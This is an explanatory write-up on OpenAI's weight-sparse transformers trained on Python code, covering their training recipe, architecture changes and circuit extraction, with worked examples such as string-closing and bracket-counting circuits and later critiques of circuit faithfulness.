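Reducing L0 linearly makes the last part of the reduction very steep in proportional terms. If the target is one nonzero weight in a thousand, reached halfway through training, about half of the weights are still nonzero at the 25% mark, 10% at the 45% mark and 2% at the 49% mark. The final twentyfold reduction takes place in the next 1% of training. Gao and colleagues found it better to spread annealing over 80% of training for their largest and sparsest models.

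The recipe raises the learning rate as the number of nonzero weights (L0) falls. It multiplies an ordinary schedule, which warms up briefly and then declines, by 1/√L0. Cutting L0 to a quarter doubles this factor, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies the factor by about 32. Gao and colleagues introduced the factor because sparser models trained better with larger learning rates.

A likely explanation is that each remaining weight has to be larger. When a neuron adds up n independent inputs of similar size, the typical size of the sum grows with √n, so a neuron with a hundredth of its former inputs needs weights about ten times as large to produce sums of the same size. Larger weights need larger steps, which also make it easier for a missing connection to return.

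Training keeps only the largest weights, except that each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights. Even with this minimum, many neurons "die", or stop activating permanently, which wastes computation.

### Changes to the transformer

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Gao and colleagues changed several parts, mostly so that zeros stay meaningful or so that the few nonzero weights can be used for more interesting computations.

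**RMSNorm** rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer and keeps zero channels at zero. GPT-2 instead uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of all channels. If four channels hold (4, 0, 0, 0), their average is 1, and LayerNorm turns them into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). RMSNorm only divides by the root-mean-square, which is 2 here, and gives (2, 0, 0, 0). Its learned scaling factors can also be multiplied into the next layer's weights without adding nonzero weights, because zero times any factor is still zero.

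**Small attention heads.** Most of the models have 16 channels per head, so a stream of 2,048 channels has room for 128 heads in each layer. Each head has its own attention pattern, so having more heads makes it less necessary for different tasks to share one. Gao and colleagues had the informal impression that smaller heads respond to single concepts more often. However, small heads run less efficiently.

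**Attention sinks.** A head normally spreads a total attention of 1 over the tokens it can see, even when none of them is relevant. Some of the models add a learned constant b for each head:

attention to token j = exp(s_j) / ( exp(b) + Σ exp(s_k) )

The score s_j measures how well token j's key matches the query. If two tokens both score 0, an ordinary head gives each an attention of 0.5. With b at 4, each gets only about 0.02, so the head copies almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found that adding b produced cleaner attention circuits.

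Some predictions need only the latest token. In Python code, for example, "import" usually comes before the name of a module. For these predictions, the model has a dense bigram table with one row and one column for each of the 2,048 tokens in its vocabulary. It looks up the latest token's row and adds it to its final scores for the next token. All of the table's entries, about 4.2 million, can be nonzero. This is an exception to weight sparsity, but each entry is easy to interpret because it only makes one token more or less likely after another. Without the table, the model would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to memorise these pairs.

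**Sparse activations.** Wherever a component reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes something in between, the model keeps only the quarter of values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. For example, (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0). The model does not do this to the residual stream, where outputs from many layers add up. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between accuracy and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

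Most of the models also have no positional embeddings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. Some earlier models stored positions in separate channels that other components could read but not change. Attention patterns in those models were sparser and easier to interpret.

### Model size and data

Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and a context length of 256 tokens. In one comparison, the total number of weights ranged from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion, and the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. Because the embeddings are sparse too, Gao and colleagues could make a model wider without increasing its number of nonzero weights.

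The sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand, which leaves each neuron with a few inputs. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI (2025) describes the idea as giving each neuron "only a few dozen connections", which would be 1% or 2% of 2,048 possible inputs.

The models learned from 35 billion tokens of Python code that other OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, had generated. About 10 billion were simple, repetitive code, and the rest were closer to ordinary Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple data would make interesting circuits appear in small models, but they did not test how much it helped. Simple, repetitive code may well need simpler circuits than ordinary text, so the recipe might not work as well on other data.

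Other researchers have since used the method on different data. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with 415.7 million parameters to predict proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Its sparsest models have 90% of their weights at zero, so a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs has about 205 on average. These models are far denser than OpenAI's sparsest models, though both are called weight-sparse.

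### Which choices mattered

Gao and colleagues tested many of their choices by changing one at a time and training again.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Essential for stable training |
| Warming up the learning rate over the first 1% of training | Critical at high learning rates; substantially lower loss |
| Annealing from dense to sparse | Substantially better training |
| Multiplying the learning rate by 1/√L0 | Annealing brought no benefit without it |
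| Bigram table | Lower loss |
| Attention sinks | Little effect on loss |
| Positional embeddings | Little effect on loss |
| At least four weights per neuron | Higher loss; unclear effect on interpretability |

The first four all concern the training process. A model that loses most of its connections while its learning rate is rising can easily become unstable, which is probably why clipping and warmup matter so much. Annealing and the higher learning rate also have to be used together. A researcher who tried annealing with an ordinary learning rate could wrongly conclude that annealing was useless.

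Slow annealing may not be necessary, however. Gao and colleagues also tried schedules that removed most weights within the first few training steps, and the final loss was similar. This would matter for larger models, because a slow schedule keeps the model fairly dense for much of its training.

The minimum of four weights per neuron is the most doubtful choice, and Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again. It may keep useless neurons active when they would otherwise have died, which could make randomly chosen neurons look less interpretable.

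A bug made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a fairly small number of steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually. The researchers kept the bug because fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both accuracy and interpretability.

These tests mostly compare loss, and their models had 256 to 1,024 channels, fewer than most of the models in the main experiments. The tests are better evidence about how to train a sparse model than about how to make one interpretable. These goals can conflict. For example, training on more tokens reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

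### Why not penalise nonzero weights?

Instead of fixing the number of nonzero weights, researchers could add a penalty for each one to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · L0

With an L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero weights, training could determine how many weights are worth keeping. But the count stays the same when a weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, or from 0.01 to 0.001. It changes only when a weight reaches or leaves zero, so the penalty has no useful gradient for the optimiser to follow.

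Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solve this by multiplying each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1. A learned number, log α, controls how often the gate is open. The penalty then applies to the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly with log α. Each gate comes from a random number u between 0 and 1:

s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β )

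z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range slightly, for example to between γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, and then cuts off both ends. As a result, the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Louizos and colleagues call this the hard concrete distribution. The probability that a gate is not zero is

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β · log(−γ/ζ) ).

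With β = 0.5 and log α = 0, this is about 77%.

Gao and colleagues compared this method with keeping the largest weights on a small language-modelling task. They had to modify it first, because with a strong penalty the model often switched off all of its weights and stopped learning. They started with some weights already off, and set a lower limit on the penalty so that further sparsity would not reduce it. The method still had a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights at every level of sparsity.

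Gale and colleagues had found a similar pattern in more than 4,000 experiments with several methods. On English-to-German translation, the L0 penalty was among the best methods at low and medium sparsity, but gradual magnitude pruning did better at high sparsity and trained 1.24 times as fast. On ResNet-50, hundreds of attempts with the penalty produced only networks that kept all their weights or did little better than guessing.

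One reason may be that the network in use differs from the one in training. After training, the method replaces each random gate with a fixed value:

ẑ = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ))

With log α = 0, the gate is zero in 23% of training samples, but its fixed value is 0.5, so the weight stays in the final network. For the fixed value to be zero, the gate has to be zero in about 77% of training samples. Because of this gap, an image classifier trained by Gale and colleagues was sparse during training but had no zero weights afterwards.

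Random gates may also do more harm in very sparse networks. A neuron with 1,000 inputs barely changes if one gate happens to close, but a neuron with four inputs may lose a quarter of its information. Keeping the k largest weights avoids both problems, since it uses no random gates and the model trains with the same zeros it will have in use. It also sets L0 directly, whereas with the penalty, researchers have to try different values of λ until the model has about the right number of nonzero weights.

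## How small and how readable are the circuits of weight-sparse transformers?

On simple Python tasks, the circuits that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse models have about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits for the same tasks in dense models. The simplest has nine edges, and a person can follow all of them. Most of the others are far larger. The researchers studied three circuits closely and understand one of them only partly.

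### Finding the smallest circuit

A layer with thousands of neurons has too many nodes for anyone to test by hand, even if each has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues freeze the trained model and let an optimiser choose the nodes. Every node i has a number τ_i between −1 and 1, which sets a switch m_i:

m_i = 1 if τ_i > 0, otherwise 0

x_i′ = m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · x̄_i

Here x_i is the node's normal activation and x̄_i is its average over the training data. A node keeps its normal activation when its switch is on and is fixed at its average when the switch is off (mean ablation). Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and token position, so the search can't choose different nodes for different prompts. This is why Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as global.

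The switch jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in τ_i usually has no effect and the ordinary gradient is zero. The researchers therefore use a surrogate gradient, running the model with the real switches but calculating the gradient as if each switch were a smooth sigmoid curve. A node with τ_i = −0.05 is completely off, but the surrogate gradient still estimates whether switching it on would help, and a few training steps may raise τ_i above zero.

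The optimiser minimises

task loss + c · (number of nodes that are on).

Tuning starts with c at 0.0001, so a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001. The results depend heavily on c and seven other settings, so Gao and colleagues tuned them separately for every combination of model and task, running 256 searches each time. The first searches usually produced poor circuits, and the last ones produced much better circuits. A better search might find smaller circuits still, so the reported sizes are upper limits.

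After the search, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically assigns the right answer a probability of 86% (e^−0.15). Guessing between two answers would give 50% and a loss of 0.69. The researchers also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores, because its confidence is often badly calibrated once most of the model is held constant. They are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

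Searching for circuits by ranking nodes on a gradient-based estimate of their influence gave much larger circuits than the learned switches did at every target loss. The random gates from the L0 penalty also did no better than the learned switches.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. Each task is a piece of Python code that stops just before a token with two plausible values, and the earlier code determines which is correct. The table shows six of the tasks.

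| Earlier in the code | Choice |
|---|---|
| A string opens with a single or a double quote | `')` or `")` |
| A list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
| A variable starts as a set or as a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| A loop begins with `for` or `while` | `in` or `:` |
| A loop has one variable or two | `range` or `enumerate` |
| A file to be opened has a certain name | `'r'` (read) or `'w'` (write) |

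After the search removes nodes, the researchers count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. They average these counts with a geometric mean so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 505.

In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on their training data, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Widening the sparse models without adding nonzero weights made the circuits even smaller and improved the models' predictions.

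Part of the 16-fold gap must come from counting edges, because a dense model has more edges between the same set of nodes. A replication from February 2026 avoids this problem by counting nodes. It tested models trained on short English stories on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication fixed switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which usually gives much smaller circuits, so its circuit sizes are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. But it suggests that the advantage of sparse models is real and varies from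 task to task.

Even if a circuit can do a task alone, the model might have other mechanisms that can do it too. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the opposite test, fixing only the circuit's nodes at their average values and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the rest of the model has no adequate backup. Performance fell slightly more when they removed larger circuits. Stricter tests than these two are needed to show that the nodes have the same function in the circuit as in the full model.

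### Closing a string

A circuit with few edges isn't necessarily one a person can understand, so Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand. They chose simple-looking circuits from two models and spent about one researcher-day on each. Part of that time was spent removing nodes that the search had kept even though they barely affected the loss. The researchers checked their descriptions with activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value from another prompt to see whether the output changes as expected.

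These circuits are a favourable sample. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the average circuits had hundreds or thousands of edges.

The simplest of the three closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. OpenAI describes it in four steps, which the channel and neuron numbers in the paper make it possible to follow exactly:

1. The embedding marks an opening single quote in residual channel 205 and an opening double quote in channel 207.
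2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 2790 reads the single-quote channel and neuron 863 reads the double-quote channel. Both write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote, while channel 460 becomes positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the opening quote. It uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value, so it finds the quote with the first and copies the type from the second.
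4. The head writes the copied value to channel 83. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single quote more likely.

Suppose the query-key score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. If channel 460 gives a value of +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote, and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 for a double quote and −0.95 for a single one, and the words inside the string hardly affect the result.

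The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading in |
|---|---|---|
| Channels the MLP reads (205, 207) | 2 | – |
| MLP neurons (2790, 863) | 2 | 2 |
| Channels the MLP writes (985, 460) | 2 | 4 |
| Channels the attention head reads (985, 460) | 2 | – |
| Query, key and value | 3 | 2 |
| Channel the attention head writes (83) | 1 | 1 |

The query needs no incoming edge because it is nearly constant. With every possible connection within the MLP and within the attention head, as in a dense model, the same 12 nodes would have 15 edges. The counting method makes less than a twofold difference here, but it could matter much more in a circuit with hundreds of nodes.

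Gao and colleagues also tested the circuit on ordinary training data. Fixing the query at a constant everywhere raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant reproduces most of the query's effect. The head's output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The researchers picked this node because it is unusually clear, and some other nodes in their circuits respond to more than one thing.

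The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have only 41 edges in the whole model, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone who came across these four components without knowing about the task could work out the circuit by examining those edges.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit predicts whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. The model does this by averaging over all the tokens so far. This is cruder than the method a programmer would probably use, which is to add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket.

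The token `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds these up, so its activation is high at opening brackets. The attention head's query is close to zero, so every token gets the same attention. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the head's output is therefore proportional to k/n. The head writes this to residual channel 1249, which acts as a measure of the list's nesting depth.

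A second head, in layer 4, turns that measure into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested. It uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink, the learned constant b that takes up attention when no token scores highly. If b is 10 and there is only one token to attend to, that token gets about 2% of the attention when its score is 6 and about 98% when its score is 14. The head writes almost nothing for a flat list, but for a nested list it writes a positive value that makes `]]` more likely.

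Averaging should lead to two kinds of mistake. The simplified numbers below assume that the model predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.15.

| Code | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with an extra `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |

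Gao and colleagues observed both mistakes. In their example, a comment ending in an unmatched bracket made the model close a flat list with `]]`. With long nested lists, the activation of channel 1249 and the probability of the right answer both fell as the list grew, until the model preferred `]`. They tested the long lists on the full model, with no nodes switched off.

This is the paper's best evidence that a small circuit can explain the full model. The researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour on inputs unlike those they had extracted it from, and the predictions could easily have failed. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, but Gao and colleagues report the comment attack only for the sparse model. The dense models may well compute a similar average, although long lists could also cause errors in models that count in other ways.

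Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit to seven nodes and four edges by rescaling some nodes as well as deleting others. Attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249 and seems to amplify the output of layer 2, so they removed the layer 3 attention and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. To check this, they replaced the layer 3 output with a linear function of the layer 2 output. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 output to zero, so most of the layer 3 output is redundant. They made a similar simplification to the last MLP layer. They warn that rescaling nodes in this way can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

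### Tracking the type of a variable

The third task depends on a variable's initial value. After `current = set()`, a later use of `current` should continue with `.add`, while after `current = ""` it should continue with `+=`.

The model seems to find the variable's type in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name, "current", onto the `set()` or `""` token. Later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies its type to the end of the code. The model can't get the type from the earlier "current" because that word comes before the type, and a transformer of this kind passes information only forwards.

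Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the other two. They believe the model uses these two steps, but could not separate the circuit into a few parts with clear meanings.

The number of connections the main parts have in the full model is a better guide to the difficulty than the number shown in the finished diagram.

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges in the full model |
|---|---|---|
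| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key pair, 1 value channel | 41 |
| Variable type | 4 query-key pairs, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Parts left out of the bracket circuit | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 |

Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the bracket circuit without data from the task, and the same may be true of the variable-type circuit. Both circuits come from a model that anyone can download. It has about 400 million parameters in total, according to its hosting page, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

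### Describing single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something different elsewhere. The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested therefore have to hold for any text like the model's training data. Because even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the search for rules. For each weight, they collected the positions that account for 90% of its effect on the model's predictions, with eight tokens on either side. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then proposed 100 rules written as short Python functions, and they kept the highest-scoring one.

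The score combines the share of lost performance that the rule recovers with the share that its opposite recovers:

score = min(rule's share, 1 − opposite's share)

A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

Deleting one weight from OpenAI's sparse model, for example, raised the loss by 0.00042. The best rule for when the weight mattered was that the current token was `import` or `from`. Keeping the weight active only on those tokens restored all of the lost performance, and keeping it active only on other tokens restored none.

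A rule that is true at a random 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the loss, and its opposite would recover about 60%, so the rule would score 0.4. Rules can apply to at most half the positions, so a random one should score no more than about 0.5. With 100 attempts per weight, a rule could still fit one body of text by luck. The tests on unseen text guard against this. In the strictest of these tests, a rule's average score over ten separate pieces of text had to be at least 0.75 and clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

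The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rules | One unseen text | Ten unseen texts, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model, about 99% sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, about 98% sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model of the same design, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

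The paper's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights in sparse models as 12% to 31%. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35%, which matches the results on one unseen text. The lower figures from the strict test are the safest to rely on. The two story models give the most direct comparison because they have the same design and training data. Under the strict test, the share of interpretable weights is about six times as large in the sparse story model as in the other.

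Weights in sparse models are also easier to test, because deleting one tends to do more damage. Many weights in dense models have effects too small to measure reliably. About a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking of the four models when they compared weights of similar impact, so ease of measurement can explain only part of the gap.

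The exact pass rates depend on the language model that writes the rules. Replacing Gemini with three other language models changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, though the ranking stayed the same. The choice of text probably matters too. OpenAI's training data is not public, so the study used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a public viewer for the same model and describes a similar problem. Existing Python datasets contained comments and names that the model had not learned, and its neurons looked easier to interpret on simplified code. The pass rates might therefore be higher on text closer to the training data.

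Most of the successful rules concern a single token, such as whether it is a digit, but some weights need more context. One weight in OpenAI's model makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the rule to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

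Testing single weights can also show that a neuron's label is too simple. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, but separate rules link different weights among its nine incoming ones to numbers of one, two or three digits. In the string-closing circuit, the weight that brings the double-quote signal into neuron 863 scored 0.99 on general code. The circuit explains the neuron's part in closing strings, but it leaves out the neuron's three other incoming weights, and the best rule for one of those scored zero.

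A weight may fail the test because its function, though clear, is hard to express as a short Python test. For example, the weight may respond to any phrase that refers to a person.

### Mixed meanings and meaningful strengths

Many nodes still don't have a single meaning, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as only "somewhat interpretable" and note that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts.

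A node can also have one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. This is convenient in the string-closing circuit, where the sign separates double from single quotes, but less so in a neuron that Lin and colleagues show. That neuron has its strongest positive activations on the keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones on the function `sorted`. Their viewer therefore gives each neuron two labels, though they warn that the viewer and its labels are not yet fully validated.

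The strength of an activation can carry information too. In the bracket circuit, one node has three typical levels, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Labelling this node "inside a list" would leave out its strength, which explains why the model makes mistakes on long lists. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which helps the model attend to recent tokens.

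Gao and colleagues measured how much the strengths matter by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, a low one ℓ and a high one r:

x_i → ℓ if x_i < (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

Many circuits still worked, but results varied a lot. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally did better. At a given model size, more nonzero weights also helped, though they make circuits larger. The sparsest models therefore have the smallest circuits, but their nodes may be harder to describe as on or off.

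## Do the extracted circuits show what the model really computes?

Extracted circuits do not reliably show what the model computes. The search for a circuit switches off some nodes, and the remaining nodes can form a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Such a circuit gives the right answers but lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit works as the full model does, beyond giving the same answers on the test prompts. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found several such circuits in small weight-sparse transformers. This is the same replication that found smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones.

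### How a search can build its own mechanism

Suppose three nodes, P, Q and R, contribute to a model's choice between "she" and "he". For a female name, P adds 1, Q adds 2 and R subtracts 2. For a male name, the signs reverse. A positive total gives "she" and a negative total gives "he". Switching a node off replaces its value with its average over many names, which is zero for all three nodes.

| Nodes left on | Total for a female name | Answer |
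|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 1 | she |
| Q | 2 | she |
| P and R | −1 | he (wrong) |
| Q and R | 0 | undecided |

In the full model, Q and R cancel out and P determines the answer. But a search for the smallest circuit with the lowest loss would choose Q alone, because Q's total of 2 makes the answer more confident. This circuit passes both tests that Gao and colleagues used, since it can do the task by itself and switching it off ruins the full model's performance, but it leaves out P and R.

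A search has far more combinations to choose from in a larger model. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar searches did well on image tasks in networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the searches must have created the mechanisms they found.

### Four comparisons with the full model

Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and compared their circuits with the full models. In the ordinary pronoun task, "when leo ran to the beach," continues with "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that prompts with a male name had to continue with "is" and prompts with a female name with "when". The search still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, which means that it typically gave the nonsense answer a probability of more than 95%. This circuit had about 30 nodes, while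 a circuit with a similar loss on the real task had about 10.

The nonsense circuit may partly reflect what the full model computes, since the model does distinguish male from female names and the search only had to connect that distinction to the wrong words. Even so, a threefold difference in circuit size is a small gap between a real task and an invented one.

One circuit for the real pronoun task leaves out an attention pattern that the model relies on. All its attention nodes belong to one head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the circuit has no query or key nodes, so every token gets the same attention. The circuit still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. In a prompt of eight tokens, the head would copy an eighth of the name's value and almost nothing from the other tokens.

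A reader of this circuit would think the model averages over the whole prompt, and could wrongly predict that it would mix up two names in the same prompt. The real head may be able to pick out one of them. Simplifying a query can still be reasonable. Gao and colleagues treated the query in their string-closing circuit as a constant, but they checked this simplification in the full model on ordinary training data.

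Some nodes represented something different after the search switched off the nodes around them. One circuit predicts "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. At the end of the prompt, one of its nodes is positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male. In the full model, that node's activation at the same position doesn't depend on the first name. Similarly, one node in a punctuation circuit separates questions from statements, but in the full model it doesn't do so at the end of a sentence.

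This can happen because a node's activation depends on earlier nodes. If one earlier node adds a gender signal and another subtracts it, the signal appears only when the second node is off. A third example from Drori looks less serious. The node is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model, so it seems to separate male and female names in the same direction in both.

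The last comparison used prompts unlike those in the search. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so two different rules for choosing the pronoun fit them all.

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
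| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

Drori ran the search 100 times on a sparse model with 3,072 channels, changing the random starting values and the order of the prompts. 77 of the runs reached a loss below 0.15. The full model was right 89% of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it must mainly use the first name. Many of the 77 circuits used a different rule, because they gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

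Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably fix this problem, but researchers often don't know which prompts are missing. Comparing circuits from several runs on new prompts can at least show that something is wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar spread among subnetworks of BERT.

### The normalisation loophole

A transformer's final normalisation layer divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model calculates its scores for the next token. Switching off most nodes shrinks the stream, so the layer divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left.

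Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the channel that favours the right answer, and the stream's three other channels are zero. The layer divides each channel by the root-mean-square of all four.

| | Stream | Divided by | Favoured channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Circuit with one node | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Same circuit, scale frozen | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.2 |

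Drori found that the residual stream was smaller in the circuits than in the full models. The normalisation layers therefore divide by smaller numbers in a circuit, which amplifies the remaining nodes, so one node can appear to have the effect of ten. To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers its normalisation layers divided by, and used the same numbers in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

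On the same-gender prompts, circuits from the model with 3,072 channels generalised better with freezing, but those from a model with 1,024 channels generalised worse. Each set of 100 runs shared one group of tuned search settings, and Drori suggests that lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, though it doesn't make every circuit faithful.

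Gao and colleagues rescale a circuit's final scores, which may leave a similar loophole. A large enough scaling factor can turn a weak but consistent preference for the right answer into a confident one.

### Should switched-off nodes be zero or average?

Drori usually got smaller circuits by fixing switched-off nodes at zero than by using OpenAI's mean ablation, which is surprising. Suppose a node is always close to 5 and later neurons need that value to work normally. Mean ablation keeps the node at about 5 even when it is outside the circuit. Zero ablation removes that value, so one would expect the search to need more nodes to compensate. A commenter on Drori's post, who appears to be from the OpenAI team, wrote that their own experiments generally gave smaller circuits with mean ablation.

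In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The four comparisons are therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI's circuits than about Drori's own. They show how this kind of search can fail, but Drori did not repeat them on the Python circuits.

Mean ablation also has problems. A node that is always either −1 or 1 can have an average of 0, and setting it to a value it never normally takes may affect later layers unpredictably. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural values should harm performance much more often than they help. This is reasonable for nodes chosen in advance but less convincing when an optimiser chooses them, because it selects for the rare combinations that help.

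Fixing a node at a constant can also hide its importance. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that normally uses modules 1 and 2, but uses module 3 as a backup whenever module 2's activation is zero. If module 2's mean activation is zero, mean ablation triggers the backup and makes module 2 look useless. Replacing module 2's activation with one from another prompt would not trigger the backup, so performance would fall.

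To catch such cases, Gao and colleagues rely partly on the opposite test, which switches off only the circuit. This test rules out circuits that the model can do without, but a node like Q in the first example still passes.

They make a stronger case for mean ablation over activation patching, which swaps activations between two similar prompts. In their variable-type task, the two prompts use the same variable name and differ only in whether the variable is a set or a string. A node that carries the name has the same activation in both, so patching the node changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant. Mean ablation removes the name and shows that the model needs it. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but gave less satisfactory circuits.

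### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a stricter test. Researchers first write down what each node in the circuit represents. The test then makes two kinds of replacement:

1. It gives a node in the circuit its activation from another prompt for which the node should mean the same thing.
2. It gives nodes outside the circuit their activations from randomly chosen prompts.

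In the string-closing circuit, for example, the test could replace the signal for a double quote with the signal from any other prompt that has a double-quoted string. It could replace the activations of irrelevant nodes with those from prompts that have single quotes or no strings at all. The test works backwards from the output and makes such replacements at every step, so one run can combine activations from many prompts. If the description of the circuit is right, performance should barely change.

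The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* measures the result as a share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the full model's loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with the wrong labels at random. If these losses are 0.2, 0.65 and 2.0 respectively, the description recovers 75%.

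Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Their nodes meet the first condition on only some tasks, because the strength of an activation often matters. If a node in the bracket circuit were labeled only "inside a list", the test could swap its activations for flat and nested lists and change the model's answer.

The second condition, even by itself, is much harder to meet than mean ablation. Suppose a circuit contributes 1 towards the right answer, and 100 irrelevant nodes each vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mean ablation sets these nodes to zero. If they take independent random values instead, their sum has a standard deviation of 1 and will outweigh the circuit's contribution about 16% of the time. Redwood Research limits this noise by taking all the unimportant inputs to a node from the same prompt, which preserves some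 of their usual relationships.

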